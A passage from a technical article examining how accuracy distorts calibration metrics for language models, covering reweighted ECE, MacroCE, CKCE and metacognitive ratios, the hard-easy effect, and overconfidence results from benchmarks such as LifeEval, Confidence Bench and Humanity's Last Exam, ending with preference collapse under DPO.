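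The target accuracy determines which model has the lower ECE here. If the analyst had instead raised the weaker model to 90%, its ECE would have been 0.3 and the stronger model's would have been zero. At a common target of 75%, both would have an ECE of 0.15.

The instance-aligned control also fails this test, but it makes the weaker model look worse, whereas the other control made the stronger one look worse. Suppose the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so each model's accuracy on those 70 questions is 60/70, or 86%. The stronger model's ECE is 0.04 and the weaker one's is 0.26.

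For any perfectly calibrated model, reweighting from accuracy a down to a target t produces

ECE = μ₀ × (a − t) / a

where μ₀ is again the mean confidence on wrong answers. The penalty is zero only if the model gives every wrong answer a confidence of zero. Suppose a calibrated model with 90% accuracy gives three quarters of its answers a confidence of 1 and the rest 0.6. Its ECE after reweighting to 60% is 0.2, less than the 0.3 of the constant model. What separates these two calibrated models is discrimination, so a reweighted ECE is partly a measure of discrimination.

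The effect can be large. In the LiveBench example, a model that always reported 0.77 confidence and was perfectly calibrated before the reweighting would have had an ECE of 0.385 after it, compared with 0.534 for the thinking version of Qwen3-8B.

Statisticians call this problem label shift, a change in how common each outcome is while the scores within each outcome stay the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even an ideal, calibrated classifier needs a correction after such a shift. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that the calibration error of image classifiers generally grew as class proportions moved away from those in development.

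Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference. Researchers who compare two treatments often reweight patients so that both groups have the same mix of ages, because age affects the outcome. Here the model corresponds to the treatment, the calibration loss on each answer to the outcome, and correctness to age. The argument depends on two assumptions. Each model must have some right and some wrong answers, which is nearly always true. Confidence on right answers must also be comparable across the change in accuracy, and so must confidence on wrong answers.

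The analogy is imperfect because a patient's age is fixed before treatment, while whether an answer is correct depends on the model that wrote it. A well-calibrated model would also violate the second assumption. If its accuracy fell from 90 to 60% on harder questions, it would lower its confidence on both right and wrong answers. Reweighting shows what would happen if the model made more mistakes of the same kind but its confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stayed the same. That is useful to know for a model that may get harder questions in use, but it tests robustness more than calibration.

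A possible repair is to adjust the scores before judging them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) does this for changes in how common an outcome is, using the same odds correction that can update a trained estimator when accuracy changes. In the example, a confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9. Multiplying by (0.6/0.4) / (0.9/0.1), or 1/6, gives odds of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.6, which matches the reweighted accuracy. The repair treats calibrated models correctly, but it also gives up what Yang and colleagues wanted from the control, as a third model shows:

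| Model | Raw ECE | Reweighted to 60% | Reweighted, scores adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.9, right 60% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Plain reweighting gives the same score to the two models that always report 0.9 confidence, because they behave identically. Adjusted scores give the same result to the two calibrated models instead. No measure can do both, because the model in the first row belongs to both pairs. An analyst has to choose between measuring how a model assigns confidence and measuring whether that confidence matches its accuracy. Raw ECE at the accuracy they will actually get is the right figure for someone who will rely on a model's confidence, but it isn't enough to support a claim that larger or reasoning models are better at estimating their own limits.

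Yang and colleagues advise reporting the distribution-aligned result by default, using the instance-aligned result to corroborate it, and treating the candidate-aligned result as a diagnostic. This advice would have helped with the two calibrated models, where the distribution-aligned and instance-aligned controls contradict each other. In their experiments, those two controls agreed in 79% of cases on whether the raw ECE ranking reversed. But both sort answers by whether they were correct, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated tests would be.

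The difficulty is older than current language models. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, resampled the answers of an early question-answering system to accuracies of 10, 50 and 90% and watched its ECE change greatly. They proposed a measure that stays stable, MacroCE, which averages the error on correct and wrong answers separately and gives the two equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × [mean of (1 − c) over correct answers + mean of c over wrong answers]

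This amounts to measuring the average absolute error at a fixed accuracy of 50%. Any model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, however badly calibrated it is, so both calibrated models above would also score 0.5. Si and colleagues concede that some uses call for intermediate confidence, which their measure discourages.

They also checked whether their measure reflects usefulness by asking 20 people to judge 100 of the system's answers, shown with different kinds of confidence. A crude confidence of 0 or 1, based on whether successive training versions of the system had agreed, had an ECE of 0.331, compared with 0.047 for temperature-scaled confidence. People nevertheless did slightly better with the crude version, with an F1 score (which combines the share of correct answers they accepted and the share of accepted answers that were correct) of 0.58 against 0.54. This is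 weak evidence, with only five people per condition, but it is consistent with MacroCE, which was also better for the crude version.

### Comparing methods on the same answers

The objection applies to comparisons between models, but not between confidence estimators that score the same answers, because accuracy is then identical. The part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy cancels out when these estimators are compared, and a lower ECE cannot come from more correct answers.

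The raw scores that Yang and colleagues publish allow this kind of comparison. They cover twelve model configurations on five question sets, or 60 settings, each with three confidence scores. Sorted by the three accuracy ranges used earlier, the average ECEs are:

| Accuracy | Settings | Mean accuracy | Stated confidence | P(True) | Sampling agreement | Agreement has the lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
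| Up to 50% | 27 | 36% | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 26 of 27 |
| 50 to 70% | 14 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 11 of 14 |
| Above 70% | 19 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 13 of 19 |

(In two settings the published errors of stated confidence and P(True) are identical, which may be a copying mistake. Agreement is lowest in both.)

Methods can be compared fairly within a row. At every accuracy level, agreement was the best calibrated of the three methods that use no labelled answers, but its lead shrank as accuracy rose. Above 85% accuracy the lead was gone, and agreement had the lowest calibration error in only four of eight settings. The clearest failure was GPT-OSS-20B on LiveBench at high effort, where the model was right 89.5% of the time and agreement had an ECE of 0.272, against 0.063 for stated confidence. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence alone could not have produced an error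 above 0.105, so agreement must have been too low on many answers.

Differences in accuracy distort comparisons between rows in the same column. The error of stated confidence halves from the first row to the second, but this may not show better self-assessment. If stated confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 0.85 in the first row and 0.84 in the second, while accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. Higher accuracy would then account for nearly all of the improvement.

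The same distinction applies to the ranking of the best estimator for each accuracy range. Within any one of those 192 settings, the estimators score the same answers, so the top-ranked estimator really is the best at that accuracy. But the slopes of the curves cannot show that an estimator is inherently better at judging confidence for strong models than for weak ones. A developer can still use the curves' crossing points to choose an estimator, as long as accuracy in deployment stays on the same side of them.

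Some methods change the answer as well as the confidence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or sampling ten answers and returning the most common one, can raise accuracy. Comparing the ECE of such a method with that of an estimator applied to the original answers is then effectively a comparison between two models. The evidence that reasoning improves calibration is strongest where higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement, as on the question set where GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 but better calibrated.

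ECE is not a sufficient measure even when the answers are held fixed, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the base rate still achieves a lower ECE than almost any other method. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced all its confidence scores with its accuracy on separate examples. ECE fell to 0.002, compared with 0.026 after temperature scaling, but log-loss rose to 1.45, compared with 0.57.

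### Comparing accuracy at each confidence value

Reweighting changes the proportions of right and wrong answers. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) addresses how often a model uses each confidence value. ECE depends on this frequency as well as on how wrong each value is, because it weights each bin by its number of answers.

Their example is a classifier that predicts 0.3 for some cases and 0.6 for the rest, when the true probability is 0.5 for all of them. The errors are 0.2 and 0.1. If a share p of the cases gets the prediction 0.3, then

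ECE = 0.2p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.1p

The ECE can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on which cases happen to be in the test set, although the classifier is equally wrong about each kind of case throughout. (The paper uses a version of ECE that is twice as large, and its printed result attaches the two shares to the wrong predictions.)

The alternative is the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE). It compares two things for each predicted value: the outcomes that actually follow it and the outcomes it implies. In the example, each prediction contributes one column to a table of probabilities. The actual columns are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the predicted ones are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). CKCE is the sum of the squared differences:

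CKCE = 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.10

The share p does not appear, because each prediction counts once however often the classifier makes it. Few predictions in real data are exactly equal, so the method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two predictions are, to combine information from nearby predictions without bins.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested CKCE on synthetic data and image classifiers, not on language models. They ranked four image models on 10,000 test images, treated that ranking as correct, and tried to recover it from random samples of 500. CKCE recovered the full order in 700 of 1,000 trials, while an earlier kernel measure did so in just over half. When they changed the brightness of the images, CKCE ranked the same model first throughout, while the earlier measure's top-ranked model changed.

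CKCE passes the test that reweighting fails, because both calibrated models have a CKCE of zero. But it does not remove the influence of accuracy that Yang and colleagues describe. A model with accuracy a that always gives a confidence of 0.9 has a CKCE of 2 × (0.9 − a)², which falls to zero as accuracy approaches 90%, just as its ECE does. CKCE is stable when the mix of questions changes but the accuracy at each confidence value stays the same. If a model is right more often at the same confidence, CKCE should change, and it does, because that confidence now means something different. A practical drawback is that CKCE counts every confidence value equally, so a value that a model hardly ever uses can affect the result as much as one it uses all the time.

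### Discrimination also depends on accuracy

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each, so reweighting them leaves it unchanged, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes for label shift in general. It could still vary with accuracy, because a model's mistakes may be easier for it to detect on tasks it is good at. When the evidence is usually clear, most errors come from the few unclear cases, which are easy to recognise as doubtful.

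*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. In three separate tasks, the models classified sentences as positive or negative, spoken or written, and complete or missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each combination of model and task had at least 10,000 trials. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, a standard measure from psychology of how well someone tells two kinds of input apart.

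Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the share of the available information that the ratings reflect, which is normally at most 1. The models' ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, although AUROC did. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on spoken and written ones, but a lower ratio.

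The ratio has limits of its own. Recent work has questioned whether it is fully independent of task performance, and it was designed for tasks with two possible responses. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that it is not well defined for open-ended questions, where the model always writes some answer and there is no two-way choice from which to calculate d′. He uses a ratio from information theory instead:

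information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

The denominator is the entropy of correctness, which is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and 0.47 bits when 90% are. A ratio of 0.3 means knowing the confidence removes 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Across four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answering TriviaQA questions, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 when answer probability was the confidence measure, and the most accurate model had the lowest ratio.

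An earlier version of the study had reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. That result came from an automatic marker that missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models wrote longer answers than others. Of the answers that human markers accepted, it had rejected 53% for one model and 26% for another. After Cacioli corrected the marks, the accuracy of Mistral 7B rose from 43 to 56%, and its ratio fell from 0.33, the highest of the four, to 0.21, the third highest. The inverse relationship weakened on TriviaQA and vanished on a second question set. Every control for accuracy takes the marks as given, so a marker that makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's can reverse a ranking before any control is applied.

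## Are highly accurate models overconfident?

A model that is right 95% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 5 percentage points on average, because mean confidence cannot exceed 100%. In general,

overconfidence ≤ 1 − accuracy

The more accurate a model is, the less overconfident it can therefore be on average. In most of the tests below, models that are right more than 90% of the time state too little confidence. Between about 75% and 90% accuracy, the results conflict, and one model can be overconfident while another with the same accuracy is underconfident. Even models with a small average error give many of their wrong answers with a confidence of 90% or more.

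### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. They report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. (Weighting the results for each set by its number of questions gives 81% and 72%, which is the same gap at a lower level.) The averages over the 11 models are:

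| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| SciQ | School science | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 94% | 82% |

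(For HaluEval, accuracy is the share of supplied answers that were true.)

The overall gap of 9 points depends on the mix of questions. Two thirds of the questions come from BoolQ and HaluEval, and models were overconfident on both. A study limited to SciQ and SAT-EN would have found the same models underconfident.

On four of the question sets, models chose their own answers and each answer was either right or wrong, which gives 44 combinations of model and question set. The model was overconfident in all seven combinations with accuracy below 50%, by an average of 41 points. Between 70 and 90% accuracy, the model was overconfident in ten of twelve combinations, and the average gap was 7 points. Above 90%, the model was underconfident in 20 of 24 combinations, and the average across all 24 was 8 points of underconfidence.

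The answer format may explain part of the underconfidence. On SciQ and the two exam sets, models had to give every option a probability, which may have led them to assign some probability to options they had ruled out. But the format can't explain the differences between models. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles, but o3's mean confidence was 82% and Gemini's was 98%.

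### LifeEval

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The model is told this radius, and a wider one makes the same question easier.

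US life tables supply the true probability. Let q(i) be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of living to age i is

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a+1)) × … × (1 − q(i−1))

and the chance that a guess k is within r years is

p = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

If a model guesses that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, with a radius of five years, p is the chance that he dies between 73 and 83. Comparing the model's confidence with p, rather than with one person's actual age at death, removes the effect of luck on each question.

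At a radius of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were very overconfident on the hardest questions and somewhat underconfident on the easiest.

Reasoning models did far better than chat models:

| Models | Mean true probability | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
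|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The slope measures how much overconfidence grows as difficulty increases. At 0, confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and at 1 it does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so the radius barely affected its confidence, which averaged 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05. Both groups' guesses were close to the best possible, which would have averaged 56.8% accuracy, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the difference in calibration.

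Memorised life tables might explain some of it. An automatic judge found strong signs of specific values from the tables in 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none from Claude Haiku 3. Yet Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and had a slope of 0.18. GPT-4o, a chat model with no such signs, had a slope of 0.60.

### The hard-easy effect

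Psychologists had found the same pattern in people long before. In a typical experiment, participants answer two-option questions, such as whether the zipper appeared before or after 1920, and state how sure they are. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people are more overconfident on harder tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which is known as the hard-easy effect. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in judgement can produce this effect, because difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence.

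The effect follows from simple algebra. Suppose confidence is correct at some accuracy a* and moves by β points for each point that accuracy a moves:

c = a* + β(a − a*)

Subtracting a from both sides gives

c − a = (1 − β)(a* − a)

If β is 1, the right-hand side is always zero. If β is between 0 and 1, the model is overconfident when accuracy is below a* and underconfident when it is above. In LifeEval, confidence rose by 46.3 points from the hardest radius to the easiest while the true probability rose by 82.4 points, so β is about 0.56. On a line through the results for these two radii, confidence equals the true probability at about 66%, which is a*.

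A β below 1 is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with 90% accuracy, half are hard, with 50%, and the model can't tell which are which. The best it can do is state 70% every time. Its calibration error over all the questions is then zero, but sorting them by difficulty reveals 20 points of overconfidence on the hard half and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy half. If the model can partly tell which questions are hard, the same pattern appears with smaller errors. This justification is weaker for LifeEval, where the prompt states the radius.

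Some psychologists doubt that the effect reveals much about judgement. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in 2000 that it nearly disappears after correcting for two artefacts. The first is that accuracy is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, so when participants happen to do badly on a set of questions, the questions look harder and the participants look more overconfident. LifeEval avoids this because its measure of difficulty comes from life tables rather than from the models' answers. The second is that confidence cannot go above 100%. At 97% accuracy, confidence can be at most 3 points too high but can be far too low, so random errors in confidence tend to produce underconfidence. This probably contributes to the results on SciQ and SAT-EN.

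### Movies, toys and restaurants

If β is close to zero, a model has roughly the same confidence in everything. Ravikumar (2026) found nearly this pattern in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, an audit of four models. Each model was given the last 30 items a user had watched, bought or reviewed, and recommended ten more, with a confidence for each. A recommendation counted as correct if the item existed in the catalogue, whether or not it suited the user.

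The catalogues were MovieLens (62,423 films), Yelp (150,346 local businesses) and Amazon's toys and games (890,874 products). Across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, the share of real items ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%, while mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86%. Confidence varied more between models than between catalogues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 73% and Mistral Large 85%.

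On films, between 97.3% and 99.4% of the recommendations existed, and all four models were underconfident. On toys, at most 50.7% existed, and all four were overconfident, by 24 to 43 points. On Yelp, GPT-OSS-120B was overconfident and the other three were underconfident.

Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how good a recommendation was rather than how likely the item was to exist. Mentioning the catalogue in the prompt changed their confidence, but not in a consistent direction. On Yelp, it raised Llama 3.3's mean confidence from 75% to 86% and lowered Claude's from 67% to 53%, although both models then recommended more real businesses. The audit is therefore better evidence that confidence can stay nearly constant than that models misjudge what they know.

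Whether the models seemed overconfident or underconfident also depended on how the audit decided that an item existed. Ravikumar checked a sample of recommended toys by hand and found that 48.9% were in the catalogue. A common text-matching rule counted 93.8% of the same toys as present. With that rule, the models would probably have seemed underconfident on toys too.

### Frontier models in 2026

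Results for newer models conflict. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes work with researchers at Princeton in which models rated their own success after each attempt at a web-search task. Older models such as GPT-4 Turbo were overconfident at every level of confidence. GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models were underconfident, and GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence where its success rate was 75%. Kirgis suspects that developers overcorrected after seeing how overconfident earlier models were. The post gives no sample sizes.

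In July, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter exact calculation and a quarter the recall of single words from well-known books. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered everything three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. A selection of the results:

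| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

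Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differ by less than 2 points in accuracy, but the older model's calibration error is twice as large. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial and word questions. Newer models are not always better calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is one of Google's more recent models and had the worst calibration of all 15.

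Some of the underconfidence comes from the design of the test. The prompt instructed models to state a confidence of 25 if they were guessing among the four options, and the stronger models mostly did so on the unknowable questions. They got far more than a quarter of these questions right, so background knowledge apparently helped with questions that were supposed to require pure guessing.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This sounds worse than it is, because part of the Brier score depends only on accuracy, and that part is smaller at 25% accuracy than at 65%. Claude Opus 4.1, with 67.3% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.191, is one of the five. Stating 67.3% for every answer would have scored 0.220, so its confidence was worth something.

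### Ninety-eight per cent sure

The strongest evidence of overconfidence in accurate models comes from a September paper, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez gave one leading model from each of six companies 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents. A typical question was whether a fund's rules allowed it to buy more of something, which required finding several documents and combining their information. The models could search only the documents that contained the answer in the clean condition, but had to search the whole collection in the buried condition. Each model made three attempts at every question and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Most of the models also took an easier test, reading values from images of charts.

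The table gives accuracy first and mean confidence second. (The averages for the two document conditions come from the published results for each confidence range and leave out answers without a numeric confidence.)

| Model | Charts | Clean documents | Buried documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 97% / 98% | 83% / 98% | 79% / 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97% / 89% | 89% / 92% | 81% / 88% |
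| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96% / 90% | 87% / 92% | 74% / 85% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95% / 94% | 83% / 96% | 74% / 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84% / 98% | 85% / 100% | 73% / 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | not tested | 89% / 91% | 81% / 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident on all three tasks, which nearly matched its accuracy on the charts but was 19 points too high for the buried documents. On the clean documents, all 123 of its answers had a confidence of at least 90%. Fable 5's confidence stayed near 90%, so it was underconfident on the charts, nearly calibrated on the clean documents and overconfident on the buried ones. Burying the documents lowered accuracy by 9 points on average but confidence by only about 4. This is the hard-easy effect again, in much stronger models than those in LifeEval.

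The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 41 questions and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" when the reference was "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such equivalents would change 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of all answers. That is more than the overconfidence of Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 on the clean documents, but far less than GPT-5.6-sol's 16 points.

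Kirgis and Sánchez found opposite calibration errors in two OpenAI models released within months of each other, on tasks that involved searching for information. The tasks and prompts differed, so the models may not be the cause of the difference. Neither result supports a general claim about frontier models. Whether a model is overconfident depends on its usual level of confidence and on how hard the task is.

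### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has the longest public record of calibration on very hard questions. The test contains 2,500 expert-written questions, and models state a confidence with each answer. Its leaderboard reports a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

RMS error = √( Σ (n(k) / N) × (acc(k) − conf(k))² )

When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. In August 2025, the leading entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. The current leader has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%.

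This looks like steady progress in calibration, but a model that always stated 100% would have improved too. Its error, the share of wrong answers, would have fallen from 75% to 45%. The current leader is therefore closer to constant certainty than the leader of August 2025 was. The same comparison for some of the models on *Humanity's Last Exam* is:

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always 100% confident |
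|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Calibration also depends on factors other than accuracy. The second entry on the current leaderboard has an error of only 20%, although its accuracy of 46.5% is almost the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The questions also matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident throughout ConfidenceBench, but its error of 46% at 34% accuracy almost certainly means that it was overconfident here.

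The way the organisers chose the questions makes overconfidence likely. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On a test made up of only those 100, the model would be 90% confident and have an accuracy of zero. Later models were not used in the selection, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In Sánchez's audit, success on the same questions was positively correlated across the six companies' models, although how strongly depended on the grading.

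Wrong reference answers add to the apparent overconfidence. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions on *Humanity's Last Exam* could be incorrect, and the test's creators partly replicated this. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it appears overconfident. The organisers have since released cleaned versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is 80.2% accurate on one of them, a 1,000-question subset called HLE-Diamond, so its average overconfidence there cannot exceed 20 percentage points.

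### Small gaps and large ratios

As accuracy approaches 100%, the difference between confidence and accuracy becomes a poor guide to how misleading the confidence is. A model that states 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident by only 4 points. But it implies that one answer in 100 is wrong when the true figure is five, so it understates its error rate fivefold. The ratio is

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − mean confidence)

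A model that states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points, and its actual error rate of 40% is twice the 20% that its confidence implies. Its gap in points is five times that of the more accurate model, but it understates its error rate by a smaller factor.

On the clean documents, GPT-5.6-sol's confidence implied an error rate of 1.5%, but its actual error rate was 17.1%, about 11 times as high. Fable 5's actual error rate was 1.3 times the rate its confidence implied. On SciQ, o3 was underconfident. Its confidence implied an error rate of 17%, about nine times the actual rate of 2%.

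The ratio matters when a task has many steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

Such an error changes some common measures much more than others. If a model is right 95% of the time, stating 99% for every answer instead of 95% raises the Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0491, an increase of 3%. Log-loss rises from 0.199 to 0.240, or 21%, because it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. ECE goes from 0 to 0.04, which most studies would count as good calibration. The ratio, however, becomes extremely large when stated confidence is near 100% and has no finite value at exactly 100%, so rounding can change it enormously.

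### Confidence in wrong answers

A model can be underconfident on average and still be very sure of its mistakes. If μ₁ and μ₀ are again its mean confidence on right and wrong answers, and a is its accuracy, then

overconfidence = (1 − a) × μ₀ − a × (1 − μ₁)

The first term is the excess confidence on wrong answers, and the second is the missing confidence on right ones. As accuracy rises, average overconfidence depends less on the model's confidence in its wrong answers. At 95% accuracy, the second term has 19 times the weight of the first, so a model with an average confidence of 93% on right answers (μ₁) and 90% on wrong ones (μ₀) is underconfident by about 2 points overall.

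Sánchez found that 120 of 167 wrong answers on the buried documents (72%) had a confidence of at least 80, and only 15 had a confidence below 50. With a more lenient provisional grading, that 72% falls to about 50%, because some of the confident "errors" were correct answers that the grader had rejected. The models were more accurate on the clean documents, but a larger share of their wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80 (92 of 101, or 91%, by the original grading).

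Kirgis cites another sign of the same problem, from a benchmark that lets models decline to answer. The benchmark measures how often models answer wrongly instead of declining when they don't give a right answer. More capable models tended to do worse on this measure, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.4 was heavily underconfident on the web-search task.

The differences between models are large here too. A reviewer who checked every answer given a confidence below 90 on the clean documents would have checked 82 of the six models' 731 answers and found 30 of their 101 errors. For Qwen3.8-Max, the reviewer would have found 11 of 16 errors by checking 18 answers. The reviewer would have found none of the 39 errors that GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro made in total, because neither model gave any answer a confidence below 90.

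## Can overconfidence at high accuracy be removed?

With labelled answers, a developer can lower a model's average confidence to match its accuracy without changing any answers. A more precise correction gets harder as models improve, because errors become scarce, and recent attempts to train overconfidence away have often left models far too unsure on easy questions. Some researchers argue that overconfidence is built into accurate models, because the training that makes models more helpful also pushes their probabilities towards 0 and 1, and because perfect calibration becomes impossible above a certain accuracy. Good evidence shows that training has this effect, although further training can reverse it. The limit on accuracy applies only if confidence must come straight from the model's own probabilities.

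### Preference collapse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this second stage had worsened GPT-4's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found the same pattern in six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, their average expected calibration error (ECE), calculated over the probabilities of all four options, rose from 0.062 before the second stage to 0.193 after it. Presenting the questions in the usual chat format raised it further, to 0.220.

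The rise in accuracy from 68% to 73% can't explain the rise in ECE, because higher accuracy should lower the ECE of an overconfident model. Qwen3 30B, the most accurate of the six, gained 2 points of accuracy while its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to preference collapse. (They are a different group from the Xiao and colleagues who trained one estimator on eight models' answers.) In preference collapse, a model trained on human preferences favours the preferred response much more strongly than people do. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, shows how this can happen. It uses pairs of responses in which someone preferred w to l, and minimises

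loss = −ln σ(β × ln[r(w) / r(l)])

where r is the model's probability of a response divided by its probability before this training, and β is a setting that limits how far the model can move. If a share P of people prefer w, and the data contain the pair many times in that proportion, the average loss is lowest when

new odds of w over l = old odds × [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β)

Suppose the model starts with even odds, 60% of people prefer w, and β is 0.1, a common choice. The new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so a 60% preference among people becomes a 98% preference in the model. If the data contain the pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can push the probability of w toward 1.

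Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not the letter is right. Their calibration plots show overconfidence after such training but don't isolate preference collapse as the cause, so this step of the argument is plausible but unproven.

### A threshold for calibration

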